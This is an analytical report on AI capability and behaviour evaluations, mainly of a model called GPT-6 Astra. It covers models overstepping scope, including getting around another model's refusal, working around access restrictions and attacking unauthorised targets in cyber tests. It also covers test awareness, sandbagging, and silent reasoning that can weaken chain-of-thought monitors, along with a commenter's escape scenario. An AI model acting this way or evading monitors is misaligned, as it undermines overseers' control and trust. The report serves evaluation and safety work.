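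OpenAI had also made the model less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within scope. Persistence probably helps a model with long mathematics problems, so the same training could both raise its mathematics score and make it more likely to overstep its instructions.

Press reports on the decision gave no mathematics score for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the comparison below uses the two models released before it. OpenAI produced the behaviour results itself, running the models at maximum reasoning effort and without their usual safeguards.

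| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (higher is better) | 83% | 97.6% |
| Tried to get around a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy outside the assigned target during a hard cyber task | 55.4% | 0% |

Behaviour on these tests improved from Sol to Astra as the mathematics score rose, but it got worse from Astra to GPT-6.1 Astra even though ability also rose. An assessor therefore can't use a higher mathematics score to predict whether behaviour will improve or get worse.

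Tests of propensity also give conflicting results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to attack unauthorised targets in simulations. AISI gave the models difficult cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in two of 500 when they excluded internet use more explicitly.

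AISI's result is hard to interpret because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly judged that it was in a simulation, the test is weaker evidence of how it would act outside one. But AISI notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may just have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI checked for this when it simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. The difference was about as large among tasks in which neither model's chain of thought mentioned a test.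 This is decent evidence that Astra does behave better on such tasks, but the check can't detect awareness of a test that a model never wrote down.

### Mathematics without written reasoning

Some mathematics tests measure how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. These matter much more directly to safety than other mathematics tests, because they indicate how much planning a chain-of-thought monitor might miss. Such monitoring works best if the model can't do much complicated thinking without writing it down.

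Language models need to write things down because they do a limited amount of computation before each token. When a model writes out a step, it can use the result in later steps. Without written steps, it has to finish the whole calculation internally before giving its answer. Mathematics is well suited to testing this because each step depends on earlier ones and the answer can be a single number, which leaves no room to write out steps.

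*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 test that used 37 sets of tasks. In 31 of them, including the competition mathematics, the answer was a single token. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The table compares some of Astra's scores with GPT-5.5's.

| Tasks answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
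|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-2, short-answer version | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Strategic scheming, open-ended | 36% | 85% |

Astra's gain of 49 points on the scheming questions suggests that the improvement was not limited to mathematics. There were only 97 of these questions, but the gain is far too large to be due to chance.

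*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also converts the results into a time horizon, which is probably between 15 and 40 minutes for Astra, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The same research project had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The overall estimate is weak because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets. With so few difficult tasks, the fitted curve for the short-answer tasks was nearly flat and gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people two to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. A reader objected that this assumption contradicts the original curve. The researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, so success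 on very long tasks would be surprising, but they accepted that the method was a major limitation.

Competition mathematics provides better evidence because it needs no imaginary tasks. The 897 problems alone give a 95% interval of 17 to 41 minutes, and AISI separately estimated about 30 minutes for mathematics. Because the two estimates agree, it is very likely that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.5 could. The size of the gain is less certain, partly because Astra received a different prompt, which may have helped it answer without written reasoning.

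Contamination could account for some of the fast answers, but one experiment suggests that recall is not the whole explanation. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The numbers contained no useful information but gave Astra more tokens to compute with. A model that was only recalling answers would probably have gained little from the extra tokens.

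The result also shows that a model can use irrelevant text to do useful computation. OpenAI reports that its tests have found no sign of Astra hiding necessary reasoning in unrelated text it writes. But the model doesn't need to hide a message in extra text to benefit from it, so a harmless-looking chain of thought may reveal less of the model's reasoning than its length suggests.

People disagree about how serious this is. One commenter on the September results argued that a few minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough for a model to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help. A model could also repeat this thinking during a long task. Another commenter replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little to plan an ambitious project or evade good monitors, if companies are competent and the measurements are right.

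The 80% horizon supports the less alarming view. With the imaginary tasks included, Astra reaches 80% reliability only on tasks that take people about a minute and a half. A plan that depends on many silent steps would probably fail somewhere, unless the model could check its progress between them. However, OpenAI found that Astra's control over what it writes in its chain of thought increased along with its ability to work without written reasoning. The two changes together weaken chain-of-thought monitoring more than either would alone.

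This test measures the ability that monitoring relies on models lacking, although solving a competition problem is not the same as planning to deceive someone.

### What an assessor may conclude

If a model scores high on a mathematics or puzzle test, and the evaluators have checked for contamination and cheating, an assessor may conclude that the model can solve such problems under those conditions. The assessor should also assume that anyone with similar tools and budget could get the same performance from it. The score does not prove that the model is dangerous, and it is not evidence that the model will follow instructions.

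A low score shows only that this set-up did not bring out the ability. It is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the model also fails with other harnesses, larger token limits and prompts that have worked well for similar models. This matters especially for tests without written reasoning, where a low score is the reassuring result. A developer who relies on a chain-of-thought monitor is claiming that the model can't do dangerous planning without writing out its reasoning. If the model sandbagged on the test, or needed a better prompt, its low score would make that claim look safer than it is.

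When a score jumps suddenly, the evaluator should first check the test itself by rerunning the previous model with the new harness, effort setting and version of the questions. If the previous model's score rises as much, the new model is not the cause. If the gap remains, the evaluator should treat earlier safety results as out of date, including those on behaviour, since GPT-6.1 Astra became worse at staying in scope as it became more able. If the jump is in mathematics done without written reasoning, the developer should immediately rely less on the chain of thought, even if the model's other scores have barely changed.
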